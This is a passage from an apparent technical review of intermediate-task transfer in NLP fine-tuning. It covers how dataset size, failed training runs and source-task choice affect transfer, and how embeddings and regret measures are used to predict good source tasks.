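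NLI is a much weaker source in this setting. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained LoRAs for Llama 3.2 3B on up to 10,000 examples from each of nine datasets. The MNLI LoRA raised accuracy on PAWS, a paraphrase task, from 46.30% to 57.65%. But LoRAs trained on sentiment or toxicity detection reached between 55.40% and 56.35%, so very little of the gain was specific to NLI. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy barely changed with the MNLI LoRA, going from 9.78% to 9.33%.

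On product reviews from the shop Flipkart, the MNLI LoRA lowered accuracy from 63.55% to 5.85%. About 81% of these reviews are positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral. "Neutral" is also one of the three NLI labels, and a model that gave this answer to nearly every review would score about 5%. If that is what happened, the LoRA transferred a bias toward answering "neutral", and a few labelled reviews might be enough to correct it.

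Krishna and colleagues argue that hidden properties of the source data, such as answer length and label balance, often matter more than its subject. A LoRA trained on program code raised GSM8K scores by 9.4 points, while one trained on short arithmetic problems raised them by only 3.6, a difference they attribute to the length of the answers in the training data. A LoRA trained on the original Flipkart reviews scored 77.15% on film reviews, but one trained on a version with more negative reviews scored 57.80%.

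Individual results in this grid may be unreliable. The paper gives two results for a LoRA trained on Amazon reviews and tested on Flipkart reviews, 39.95% in the main grid and 15.85% in an experiment on wrong labels. Unless the second experiment used a different set-up, retraining can change a result by more than many of the effects in the grid.

Sachdeva and colleagues' grid is more reliable because they ran every experiment with four random seeds. They trained LoRAs for three sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on 13 visual perception tasks, such as counting objects or judging which of two points is nearer. Tasks that depend on basic visual features, such as relative depth, helped the others most on average and also benefited most. Average positive transfer grew with model size, from 3 to 7 to 32 billion parameters, but negative transfer showed no consistent trend.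 In the largest model, nine of the tasks all helped one another.

That trend comes from a different comparison than MNLI's smaller effect on RoBERTa-large, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Sachdeva and colleagues measured what a LoRA does to tasks it has never seen. The RoBERTa experiments measured how much of the source's benefit remains after the model has also trained on the target, and a stronger model can learn more from the target data alone. A PGF gain can never exceed 1, but a loss from a starting score near the ceiling can be many times larger, so Sachdeva and colleagues average gains and losses separately.

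Sachdeva and colleagues also used PGF to choose training data for a task without using any of the task's own data. For Qwen-2.5-VL 7B, training on mixtures of the sources with the highest PGF worked better than training on random mixtures, and on two tasks (solving jigsaws and locating objects) it worked better than training on the target itself. The researchers call this result preliminary.

Transfer between two tasks can also work better in one direction than the other. Krishna and colleagues' MNLI LoRA helped on PAWS, but the PAWS LoRA raised MNLI accuracy only from 33.30% to 34.90%. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) studies this asymmetry across both tasks and languages by training a LoRA on each combination of task and language, testing it on all the others, and averaging each result over three seeds.

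There is some evidence that the losses occur partly because training on one task overwrites components that the other task uses. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, in Qwen2 and two Llama models, using an interpretability method to estimate which components matter most for each task. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more training on one lowered performance on the other. Freezing the shared components while training the rest recovered part of the lost performance. For similar tasks, such as MNLI and RTE, shared components might instead be the reason that training on one helps the other.

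## Experiments that vary the amount of data, and why small datasets gain most

In the transfer grids, small targets tend to gain more than large ones, but they are also different tasks. A better test of size is to shrink the training set while keeping the source and target the same. Phang and colleagues did this in 2018 by training on 5,000 or 1,000 randomly chosen examples of each target.

### One target at three sizes

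Their most informative case has MNLI as the target and SNLI as a source. Both are NLI datasets with the same three labels, so the source and target stay equally similar while the amount of target data changes. The table gives the larger BERT's accuracy on MNLI.

| Source | All 393,000 MNLI examples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| SNLI | 86.1 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| QQP | 86.1 | 75.9 | 67.5 |
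| Detecting swapped words | 84.5 | 59.1 | 35.3 |

Training on SNLI first changed the MNLI score by −0.1 points with all the MNLI data, +3.5 with 5,000 examples and +8.9 with 1,000. A model trained on SNLI and then 1,000 MNLI examples did better than one trained on 5,000 MNLI examples without SNLI. The pattern was stronger for OpenAI's first GPT model, which changed by −0.1, +9.5 and +21.1 points with the same amounts of data.

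Poor sources also did more harm when the target dataset was smaller. As MNLI's training set shrank, the effect of training on QQP first went from −0.1 to −1.2 to −2.2 points. Training on MNLI before CoLA lowered the CoLA score by 2.3 points with all of CoLA's data and by 10.0 with 1,000 examples. When QQP was the target and had only 1,000 examples, training on MNLI first added just 0.4 points. A small target is therefore more sensitive to the choice of source, and it gains only if the source suits it.

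For BERT, each reduced-data score is the best of 20 runs, so degenerate runs do not lower the baseline. But the best of 20 can still vary a lot from one set of runs to another. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so the 5,000-example limit left its data unchanged, and the experiment repeated the full-data one. The score without a source was 70.0 the first time and 74.0 the second, while the score with MNLI was 83.4 both times. The gain from MNLI was therefore 13.4 points the first time and 9.4 the second.

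### Thirty-three tasks with full and reduced data

Vu, Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on a much larger scale in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020). They took 11 tasks from each of three types (classification, question answering and word labelling) and trained the smaller BERT on every pair of source and target, adjusting all its weights. They did this with all the data for both tasks, with all the source data and 1,000 target examples, and with 1,000 examples of each. For targets with 1,000 examples, they averaged 20 runs instead of taking the best.

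Their measure is the relative gain,

g = (score with the source − score without it) / score without it

so a rise from 50 to 60 is a gain of 20%. For each target, the table uses the source of the same type that helped most, and it averages the gains over the 11 targets of that type.

| Source data | Target data | Classification | Question answering | Word labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | 6.3% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
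| all | 1,000 examples | 56.9% | 63.3% | 20.9% |
| 1,000 examples | 1,000 examples | 23.7% | 49.3% | 10.2% |

Averaged over the three task types, the gain was 5.4% with all the data and 47.0% when only the target was limited to 1,000 examples. Phang and colleagues' results also show an increase, so some increase is well supported, but the size of this one is largely due to weak baselines. CoLA's 64% gain, for example, is a rise from 4.7 to 7.7 on a scale where uninformed guessing scores 0. STS-B (29.9 to 71.2) and QQP (25.7 to 67.5) account for almost half of the 56.9% average gain for classification.

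The gain from training on SNLI before MNLI depends heavily on the baseline. Vu and colleagues found that training on SNLI first raised MNLI accuracy from 84.2 to 84.6 with all the data and from 38.7 to 70.3 with 1,000 MNLI examples. The second gain, 31.6 points, is more than three times the 8.9 points that Phang and colleagues found. The models trained on SNLI first ended up fairly close, at 70.3 for Vu and colleagues and 78.6 for Phang and colleagues, but the baselines were 31 points apart. This is partly because Vu and colleagues averaged their runs, while Phang and colleagues reported the best run of a larger model.

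A weak baseline could also explain one of Vu and colleagues' stranger results, that part-of-speech tagging was a very good source for DROP, a reading comprehension task, when DROP had few examples. BERT scored 22.4 on DROP after ordinary training on all the data and 19.4 after training on 1,000 examples. With BERT frozen and only the output layer trained, it scored 54.1. Some of the large gains on DROP may therefore come from sources that leave the model behaving more like one barely trained on DROP.

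### Whether larger sources give more

There is only weak evidence that a small target should use a module trained on the largest dataset available. Pruksachatkun and colleagues varied the amount of training data for five of their source tasks and found no substantial, consistent effect on the targets. However, a modest effect would have been hard to detect, because they used all the data for each target and RoBERTa-large gained little from most sources.

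In Vu and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 target examples, cutting the sources to 1,000 examples as well reduced the average gain from 47.0% to 27.7%. The gain fell by more than half for classification and by less than a quarter for question answering. With all 162,000 of its examples, SQuAD 2.0 was almost always the best source for question answering, but it was not the best source for any target once cut to 1,000.

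Still, well over half of the average gain remained, even though MNLI, for example, had lost more than 99% of its examples. The source models trained on so little data were also poorly trained. After three passes through 1,000 MNLI examples, BERT was only 38.7% accurate, where guessing gives 33%. A model that had learned so little NLI can hardly have passed on much of it.

The largest source was often not the best for a small target. When the targets had all their data, MNLI or SNLI was the best classification source for seven of the 11 classification targets. With 1,000 target examples, one of these two was best for only four, three of which were NLI tasks. STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are and has only 7,000 examples, was the best source for the paraphrase tasks MRPC and QQP. MRPC, with 3,700 examples, was the best source for STS-B.

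When every source had 1,000 examples, STS-B was the best source for six classification targets, including four inference tasks, so similarity between tasks does not explain everything either. Vu and colleagues suggest that predicting a degree of similarity, as in STS-B, may be more useful training than choosing a label, but they did not test this.

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, varied the size of one source, a simplified version of the commonsense dataset HellaSwag. They trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 of its examples before training on each of three targets. Even 2,000 examples noticeably improved results on all three.

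A small target dataset doesn't guarantee a gain. No source improved CB, the smallest target in Pruksachatkun and colleagues' grid, because RoBERTa-large's score was already close to perfect.

### Borrowing as a statistical estimate

Simple statistics can explain why the target's size matters so much and the source's size so little. Suppose that learning a task means estimating one number. The target data give an estimate that is correct on average but noisy, with variance V_t. The source data give an estimate with variance V_s, and it is off by an amount d on average because the source is a different task. This error d is called the bias. If the two estimates have independent errors, and the combination gives weight w to the source and 1 − w to the target, the expected squared error is

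E = (1 − w)²V_t + w²(V_s + d²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = V_t / (V_t + V_s + d²)

Putting this w back into the first formula gives E = (1 − w)V_t. The target data alone would give an error of V_t, so w is also the fraction of the error that borrowing removes.

In this illustration with invented numbers, each variance is 1,000 divided by the number of examples, and d² = 1. In the last column, the source is much less similar to the target.

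| Target examples | V_t | w, source of 400,000 | w, source of 2,000 | w, source of 400,000 with d² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 2,500 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Increasing the target data from 250 to 40,000 examples reduces the source's weight from 0.80 to 0.02. Cutting the source data from 400,000 examples to 2,000 only lowers the weight from 0.80 to 0.73. Extra source data reduce V_s but not d, so they make almost no difference once V_s is well below d². A small source can therefore beat a large one if it is more similar to the target. With 250 target examples, a source of 2,000 examples with d² = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.87, while a source of 400,000 with d² = 4 gets 0.50. Vu and colleagues found this pattern when MRPC beat MNLI as a source for STS-B.

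A source could never do harm if the model always used the best w, but sequential training doesn't choose w. The model starts from the solution to the source task and moves toward the target's solution, and how far it gets depends on the number of training steps. Phang and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs in batches of 24 examples, which comes to 125 steps for 1,000 examples and about 49,000 for all of MNLI. After 125 steps, a model may still be close to the source's solution, whether or not the source is any good.

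In the illustration, keeping w at 0.8 with 250 target examples and a d² of 25 gives an error of 16.2, four times the error from using the target data alone. This could explain why a poor source, such as MNLI for CoLA, did more damage when the target dataset was small.

The formula is a standard balance of variance against bias for a single number, whereas a language model has millions of parameters. None of the experiments here measured V_t, V_s or d for a real model. Weller, Seppi and Gardner (2022), in *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning*, call theoretical explanations for transfer an active area of research and offer only tentative ones of their own. The calculation shows that noisy data would be expected to produce this pattern, but not that they are its only cause.

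### Rescue from failed training

The other explanation is that training on a small dataset often fails outright, and a source task prevents the failure. The gain is then large because the baseline failed to train, even if the source taught the model nothing about the target.

Without a source task, Poth and colleagues' adapters scored 62.17% on BoolQ. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), who introduced the dataset in *BoolQ*, report the same development-set score for always choosing the more common answer. The gain from using MNLI as the source therefore came from getting the model to learn at all.

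Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, studied the causes of these degenerate runs, which researchers had usually blamed on small datasets or the forgetting of pretraining. In the failed runs on RTE, the training error stayed near its starting level throughout, so the model had not learned even its training examples. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes, nearly vanished in the lower layers and were usable only in the top layers. Forgetting did occur in the top layers, but Mosbach and colleagues conclude that it resulted from the failure rather than caused it.

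They then trained the larger BERT on 1,000 examples each of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI, with 25 random seeds. Many runs failed when training lasted only three passes through the data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would take, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA, so the failures were caused by too few steps. The models still scored lower than those trained on all the data because they had fewer examples to learn from.

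Another cause was that BERT's standard training recipe leaves out a correction in Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. With Adam's usual settings, the correction keeps the step size below a third of its nominal value for roughly the first hundred steps. Without it, early updates are larger, and a run can fail before the model starts learning. Restoring the correction made training on RTE more stable, especially for BERT and the related model ALBERT.

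Too few training steps may also explain Vu and colleagues' weak baselines. With 1,000 MNLI examples, BERT's average accuracy was 33.7 after one pass through the data, 37.5 after two and 38.7 after three. On STS-B, the average score rose from 3.6 to 22.8 to 29.9 over the same three passes. Both averages were still rising when training ended, so almost any useful head start would have raised the final scores.

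Phang and colleagues had already found in 2018 that an intermediate task makes training more reliable. With 5,000 target examples and 20 runs per task, training on MNLI first reduced the number of degenerate runs from five to one on SST-2 and from two to none on STS-B. It also reduced the variation between runs on CoLA and SST-2 but didn't raise the best scores on those tasks, so the average over runs can improve even when the best run doesn't.

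### Sources without reasoning in them

Chang and Lu asked whether a source needs to teach a relevant skill. HellaSwag suited this test because Pruksachatkun and colleagues had found it one of the best sources for RoBERTa-large and attributed this to the commonsense reasoning it requires. Each HellaSwag question describes an event and offers four continuations, one written by a person and three by a machine. A model may therefore learn to spot machine-written text without reasoning about events.

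Chang and Lu made two simpler source tasks. One is HellaSwag without the description of the event, so the model sees only the four endings. The other uses sentences from Wikipedia, which was already in RoBERTa's pretraining data. They cut each sentence in half and had the language model GPT-2 write three alternative second halves. RoBERTa has to pick the original.

Each source-target pair had 36 trials, covering every combination of three learning rates, three batch sizes, two warm-up settings (warm-up starts training with smaller steps) and two random seeds. The targets included RTE, WiC, SocialIQA, MedNLI (NLI on clinical notes) and three sizes of WinoGrande, in which the model uses everyday knowledge to choose the word that fills a gap.

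Both simple sources were competitive with the full HellaSwag across the targets, raising the best scores and reducing the number of degenerate runs. They helped even on SocialIQA and MedNLI, which require social and medical knowledge that the simple sources do not supply. A RoBERTa trained on HellaSwag chose the right ending 65.0% of the time when it could not see the event, compared with 84.8% when it could and 25% for guessing. It also scored 75.3% on the Wikipedia task without any training on it. Evidently, much of what the model learned from HellaSwag was how to recognise machine-written text.

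Chang and Lu trained RoBERTa on different amounts of data from one target dataset, WinoGrande. With 160 examples and no intermediate task, RoBERTa barely learned, and its training loss stayed about constant. Training on an intermediate task first improved both the best score and the reliability of training. With 2,500 and 10,000 examples, the best score improved less, but the average over the 36 trials still improved a lot, mainly because a few of the runs without an intermediate task were degenerate.

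The average in this design depends on which settings the researchers include. A high learning rate that nobody would keep can produce failed runs and exaggerate the benefit of a source. The best score is realistic only for someone who can run 36 trials and has enough validation data to choose between them. Chang and Lu also trained each source model only once, so an unusually good or bad source run would affect the results for all of its targets.

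### Why swapping words is different

Not every task of telling real text from fake is a good source. Phang and colleagues built such a task from the books in BERT's and GPT's pretraining data. They took 600,000 sentences, swapped two to four pairs of words in half of them, and trained the model to say which sentences were real. Because the text came from the pretraining data, only the task was new.

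With full target data, this source lowered BERT's average GLUE score from 80.8 to 77.4 and its RTE score from 70.0 to 59.6. With 1,000 MNLI examples, the best of 20 runs with the source reached 35.3%, close to guessing, while BERT without a source reached 69.7%.

GPT also gained from first being trained to detect swapped words. Its average GLUE score rose from 75.4 to 76.6, and its accuracy with 1,000 MNLI examples rose from 55.7% to 74.6%, close to the 76.8% it reached after training on SNLI. ELMo, an older pretrained model that is not a transformer, gained 3.1 points on the GLUE average. Phang and colleagues suggest that GPT mainly needed practice in reading an answer from its last token. GPT's gains fit this explanation, because detecting swapped words gives that practice without teaching any NLI. But it doesn't explain why QQP, which trains the same token, raised GPT's accuracy with 1,000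 MNLI examples by only 2.1 points.

Chang and Lu tried something similar on RoBERTa by shuffling the words in HellaSwag's fake endings. They also tried CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. The table shows how each source changed accuracy, first on average over the 36 trials and then in the best trial.

| Source | MedNLI | WiC | WinoGrande, 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +1.3 / +0.2 | +3.9 / −0.3 | −1.6 / −3.8 |
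| HellaSwag with shuffled fake endings | +1.4 / 0.0 | +2.8 / −0.9 | −1.7 / −3.5 |

On MedNLI and WiC, these sources raised the average score but left the best score about the same or slightly lower. Rescue alone would produce this pattern, because it reduces the number of bad runs without improving the best model. On WinoGrande, these sources did not raise even the average.

Detecting shuffled words mostly requires checking local grammar, while detecting GPT-2's fluent endings requires judging longer stretches of text. Chang and Lu hypothesize, but have not verified, that a widely useful source teaches the model to gather the meaning of the whole input into the token used for classification, which RoBERTa's pretraining never trained for that purpose. Their indirect evidence is that, with no SocialIQA training, the GPT-2 source raised SocialIQA accuracy from 35.0% to 43.2%, and HellaSwag without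 the events raised it to 44.0% (guessing gives 33.3%).

### Weighing the two explanations

Both explanations predict that target tasks with small datasets gain most and that source tasks with small datasets can be enough. They differ on whether the gain should remain once training works properly, and on whether the content of the source should matter.

*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) tested the first point by training the larger BERT on RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA with the corrected version of Adam and 20 random seeds. Several other methods for stabilising training no longer beat the baselines or longer training, but training on MNLI first still improved the average scores. Rescuing failed runs therefore accounts for part of the gains in earlier work, but training on a source task also has a benefit that a sound training recipe does not provide.

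The best runs also improved. Training on SNLI first raised MNLI accuracy by 8.9 points with 1,000 MNLI examples, even though Phang and colleagues kept the best of 20 runs. In Chang and Lu's experiments, training on HellaSwag first raised the best trial on WiC from 71.8 to 73.7 and on RTE from 85.6 to 88.4, though the RTE gain is only about eight correct answers. The 8.9 points on MNLI may partly reflect a head start, because 125 steps may have been too few for any of the 20 runs to reach its best accuracy. Phang and colleagues expected that tuning the length of training would improve results.

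Clark and colleagues' BoolQ experiments help show how the source's content matters, because they removed one kind of example from MNLI and kept the rest. On the larger BERT, with all 9,400 BoolQ examples, training on MNLI first raised accuracy from 78.1 to 82.2. Without MNLI's contradiction examples, which pair sentences that cannot both be true, accuracy was only 78.4. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on the contradiction examples, even though the remaining 262,000 or so had the same format and should have been plenty to stabilise training. Contradiction examples are plausibly what a model needs in order to answer "no" to a question about a passage.

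They also tried the sources on a recurrent network that did not use a pretrained language model. It scored 69.6 on BoolQ without a source, 75.6 with MNLI and 71.3 with QQP. Removing either the entailment or the contradiction examples from MNLI lowered its result to about 73, while removing the neutral ones lowered it only to 74.8. BoolQ's answers are yes and no, with nothing that matches "neutral", so this again suggests that the source helped through what the model learned from it.

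In these results, the role of each mechanism changes with dataset size and training recipe. With 1,000 examples or fewer and a short training schedule, much of the average gain can come from avoiding failed or unfinished training, and many unrelated sources can provide it. With a few thousand examples and a sound recipe, the gains are smaller and depend more on the source. The gain from MNLI on BoolQ for the larger BERT fell from nearly ten points with 1,000 examples to about four with the full dataset, and both mechanisms may have contributed to the difference.

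If the adapter for a small target has learned very little, a fusion layer may put high weight on the MNLI adapter simply because it is a working classifier. The activation map would look the same if the target needed NLI. Comparing the score of the target's own adapter with the score from guessing would at least reveal adapters that have learned almost nothing.

### Relative size and the way of sharing

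Dataset size also affects how best to use a source. Weller and colleagues compared sequential with joint training for all 72 ordered pairs of the nine GLUE tasks, using five random seeds and DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa. The two methods differed significantly for 53 pairs. In 49 of these, joint training was better if the target had fewer examples than the source, and sequential training was better if it had more. Their threshold for significance was loose, but it would give only about seven false positives in 72 comparisons.

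A direct test of the rule used QNLI as the target and varied the size of MNLI from a third of QNLI's size to a half, one, two and three times its size. Joint training improved relative to sequential training as MNLI grew, and the two tied when the datasets were the same size. The result also held with half of QNLI's data.

Averaged over all sources, joint training scored 52.7 on CoLA and sequential training scored 46.4. On MNLI, the largest dataset, joint training scored 80.8 and sequential training scored 84.0. The comparison doesn't include training on the target alone, so it shows which method is better for a given pair but not whether using the source helps.

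Weller and colleagues suggest that training on a large source first may change the model's weights too much for a small target to make good use of them, whereas a small source gives a large target a useful starting point. Joint training uses the target's data from the beginning, so the model cannot settle on a solution that suits only the source. In the earlier formula, sequential training can give the source too much weight when the target is small.

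In one of the four exceptions, with MNLI as the source and RTE as the target, sequential training did better, as it had in Phang and colleagues' test with GPT. This may be because MNLI and RTE are nearly the same task, so a model that stays close to the MNLI solution needs little correction from the small RTE dataset. The other three exceptions have MRPC as the target, and Weller and colleagues found no clear reason for them.

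## Attempts to predict a good source before training

A fusion layer's activations come too late to help choose sources, because they exist only after every module in the pool, and then the layer itself, has been trained. A predictor ranks the sources before any training on the source-target pair. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) treats scores computed at this stage as quick filters and separates them from scores that use the gradients or weights from training already in progress.

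### How the main predictors work

Poth and colleagues tested most of the main predictors on their grid of 42 source and 11 target tasks. Two of these predictors require neither a model nor any text. One ranks sources by size, with the largest training set first. The other ranks them by task type, placing sources with the same kind of output as the target (such as a class label or a tag for each word) ahead of the rest. It requires another rule to order the sources within each group.

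Text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, can be used to compare two datasets. Vu and colleagues ran every example in a dataset through pretrained BERT and averaged the final layer's output, first over the tokens and then over the examples, to get one list of 768 numbers per dataset. They then ranked the sources by the cosine similarity of their lists to the target's. This method ignores the labels, so a set of film reviews has the same text embedding whether the task is to judge sentiment or to guess the genre. Poth and colleagues also tried sentence embeddings, which come from a version of BERT or RoBERTa trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings.

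Task embeddings bring in the labels. Vu and colleagues adapted them from computer vision. They fine-tuned BERT on a task, then computed a gradient for each training example i, with input x_i and correct label y_i:

g_i = ∇_θ log P_θ(y_i | x_i)

The gradient has one entry for each weight in θ. The entry gives the rate at which the log-probability of the correct label changes as that weight changes. The Fisher information matrix, in the form they used, averages the products of these gradients over all n examples:

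F = (g_1g_1ᵀ + … + g_ng_nᵀ) / n

F has a row and a column for every weight, which is too many numbers to compute for BERT, so Vu and colleagues kept only the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is the average of the squared gradient for one weight, and it measures how sensitive the model's answers on this task are to small changes in that weight.

Two tasks then count as similar if they are sensitive to the same weights. Suppose a model has only three weights, and the diagonals are (4, 1, 0) for task A, (8, 2, 0) for task B and (0, 1, 4) for task C. A and B have a cosine similarity of 1, because cosine ignores the overall size of a list, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.06. Vu and colleagues made separate lists for different parts of BERT, such as the attention and feed-forward parts, and ranked the sources by each list. They then combined the rankings by summing 1/(60 + rank) for each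 source.

One way to rank sources is a short training trial, in which each source's adapter is trained on the target's data for a single pass (50 steps for 1,000 examples) and the sources are ranked by the resulting scores. Proxy classifiers need no adapter training. The target's examples are run through the model with each source's adapter in place, and a simple predictor is fitted to the resulting embeddings. Poth and colleagues used logistic or linear regression, and a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the label of the most similar example. They scored both by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the predictor on four fifths of the examples and testing it on the rest.

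### Regret, with one case worked out

Regret@k measures how much a ranking costs someone who trains on its top k sources and keeps the best result:

Regret@k = (best score from any source − best score from the top k) / best score from any source

The best source for BoolQ with RoBERTa-base was ANLI, at 76.75. If a ranking puts MNLI first, at 75.86, Regret@1 is 0.89 / 76.75, or 1.2%. If its top three also include RACE, at 76.72, but not ANLI, Regret@3 is 0.04%. Increasing k never raises the regret, but each extra source requires another training run.

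Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best source, so it doesn't show by itself whether the choice beats using no source. The scores in Poth and colleagues' RoBERTa grid give an average regret of 15.3% for training on the target alone and 14.1% for a randomly chosen source, which is barely better.

### Forty-two sources compared

The table gives Regret@3 in percent, averaged over the 11 targets. The last column gives the relative computation for one target that has 1,000 examples, where 1 is about 11 trillion multiply-and-add operations.

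| Ranking | RoBERTa-base | BERT | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.70 | 7.50 | none |
| Dataset size | 12.87 | 12.03 | none |
| Text embeddings | 3.25 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Sentence embeddings | 1.56 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Task embeddings | 5.75 | 1.80 | 30 |
| Short training | 3.31 | 3.76 | 125 |

Sentence embeddings had the lowest regret on both models and were among the methods that needed the least compute. This counts only the compute for embedding the target's texts, on the assumption that someone has already computed and shared the source embeddings. The compute therefore hardly grows with the number of sources, whereas short training has to run every source module.

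Short training did better on most targets than its average suggests. On RoBERTa, its Regret@3 was zero for classification, multiple choice and word labelling. All of its regret came from the two targets that require finding an answer in a text, where it averaged 18.2%. Sentence embeddings also did worst on those two, with a Regret@3 of 7.6%. Poth and colleagues did not try the proxy classifiers on them. On the other nine targets, the proxies' average Regret@3 was at most 1.6% for each task type, but they took 42 times as much computation as embeddings.

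The sentence encoders were trained on NLI and sentence-similarity data, including STS-B, one of the targets. This training may have helped them on the classification tasks. Regret@3 on RoBERTa also varied with the choice of encoder, from 0.47% to 2.12% across six versions, so small gaps between predictors in the table are not a reason to prefer one. All six versions still beat short training.

### Why size ranks worse than chance

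Ranking sources by dataset size gives the same list for every target, so its regret depends on whether the largest datasets are good sources. On RoBERTa, the published figures for this ranking match a top three of ReCoRD, Yelp reviews and SNLI. (ReCoRD has only about 100,000 questions, so the ranking probably counted each candidate answer as an example.) For BoolQ, the best of the three is SNLI, at 69.61, for a regret of 9.3%.

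None of the three does well on the two targets that require finding an answer in a text. The regret there was 33.2%, against 19.0% for a random choice, and these targets account for half of the gap between choosing by size and choosing at random. SNLI was also by far the worst source for word labelling. Using only the first choice was slightly worse than using no source, with a Regret@1 of 15.6%.

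In the earlier calculation with noisy estimates, extra source data cannot make up for a difference between the source and target tasks. The size of the source dataset should therefore matter more among similar tasks, and Vu and colleagues' results fit this. Their table below gives the average position of the best source in each ranking, for BERT with 1,000 target examples. In a random order, the best source's average position would be 16.5 among 32 sources and 5.5 among ten.

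| Target type | Size, all 32 sources | Size, 10 of the same type | Text embeddings, all 32 | Task embeddings, all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.8 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Word labelling | 20.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

Among sources of the same type, ranking by size did better than chance for all three kinds of target. Poth and colleagues found something similar. Putting sources of the target's type first improved the ranking in 77 of 99 combinations of target and method, and it helped ranking by size considerably. For their two answer-finding targets, for example, the best source was SQuAD 2.0, which is also the largest question-answering dataset in Vu and colleagues' collection.

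Embeddings predicted good sources better than dataset size did, but were still far from reliable. Even with task embeddings, the best classification source ranked eighth on average. Both kinds of embedding failed to identify STS-B as a good source for many classification tasks when data were scarce, and word-labelling tasks as helpful sources for DROP. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a dataset that helps many tasks but gains little from them.

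### Task embeddings beyond BERT

Task embeddings predicted good sources less well on RoBERTa than on BERT. Their Regret@1 was 3.5% on BERT and 18.2% on RoBERTa, which is worse than training on the target alone. Much of the RoBERTa regret comes from one bad choice. Regret for word labelling was 31.8%, which the scores in the grid allow only if the method ranked SNLI first for named-entity tagging. Poth and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that BERT's clustered more tightly and were near those of related tasks, while RoBERTa's were spread far apart. They suggest that distances may be less informative in a space with so many dimensions.

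Task embeddings may also have trouble with models other than RoBERTa. *Less is More* (Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik, 2024) tested them on a multilingual BERT. They did worse than text embeddings on five classification targets, with a Regret@5 of 13.1% against 6.7%, but better on three regression targets, with 3.0% against 11.1%.

A simpler way to describe a task is to use the module trained on it. *Efficiently Tuned Parameters are Task Embeddings* (2022) compared the trained parameters directly, without computing a Fisher matrix. On 22 language tasks and three kinds of small module, this comparison predicted transfer better than earlier methods and took less computation.

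*W2T* (2026) trains a network to predict from a LoRA's weights how well it will score on ARC-Easy, a set of science exam questions. Though trained only for this, the network could also identify which LoRAs in a mixed pool covering four other tasks were trained for a given one. It did this better than the alternatives on three of the tasks, but on the fourth, GSM8K, cosine similarity between the raw weights worked better. The test did not cover finding a LoRA from another task that would help, which is harder.

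### Whether the best source stays the same

All these rankings assume each target has a best source. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with soft prompts on T5-base. They trained a prompt on each of 13 sources, continued training it on each of ten targets, and repeated the second stage with three random seeds. One of their predictors averages the 100 vectors in each task's prompt and compares the averages by cosine similarity.

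| How the source was chosen | Average target score | Regret@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 77.20 | – |
| Random | 77.58 | 2.89 |
| Largest dataset | 77.72 | 2.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 77.92 | 2.32 |
| Prompt similarity | 78.11 | 2.04 |

Prompt similarity was the best of these methods, but it gained only half a point over a random source. Training on its top three sources and keeping the best gave 78.23. The targets kept all their training data, and the smallest source had 25,000 examples, so there was less to gain than in Poth and colleagues' grid and there were fewer bad sources to pick. Choosing by source size was slightly better than choosing at random in this pool.

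The best source also changed with the seed. For COPA it was MultiRC in one run, a semantic similarity task called CxC in another and QQP in the third, with relative gains of 7.7%, 16.9% and 26.8%. COPA's development set has 100 questions, and these gains are consistent with rises from 65 to 70, from 59 to 69 and from 56 to 71 correct answers. If so, the gains differed mainly because the scores without a source did, while the best score stayed between 69 and 71. The top three places in each run were also only one question apart, and no predictor can reliably forecast an order that depends on single questions.

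Lin and colleagues conclude that task type is a poor guide to transfer, while Poth and colleagues found the opposite. Some of the disagreement may come from this kind of noise. T5 also writes its answer as text for every task, which largely removes the differences in output that define Poth and colleagues' task types.

Lin and colleagues improved the predictor by matching each vector in the target's prompt with the most similar vector in the source's prompt, then averaging the similarities. This raised the nDCG, a score from 0 to 100 for the quality of a whole ranking, from 81.9 to 82.5. A random order scored 77.9. The new method still did poorly on tasks that require reasoning, and the study covers only one model and one kind of module.

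### A pool of 1,553 sources

Earlier studies chose among fewer than 50 sources, while public collections hold many thousands. Schulte and colleagues built a pool of 1,553 source datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for models and data, and tested it on eight targets with 1,000 examples each. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on every source-target pair, more than 12,000 in total, to find out which sources actually helped.

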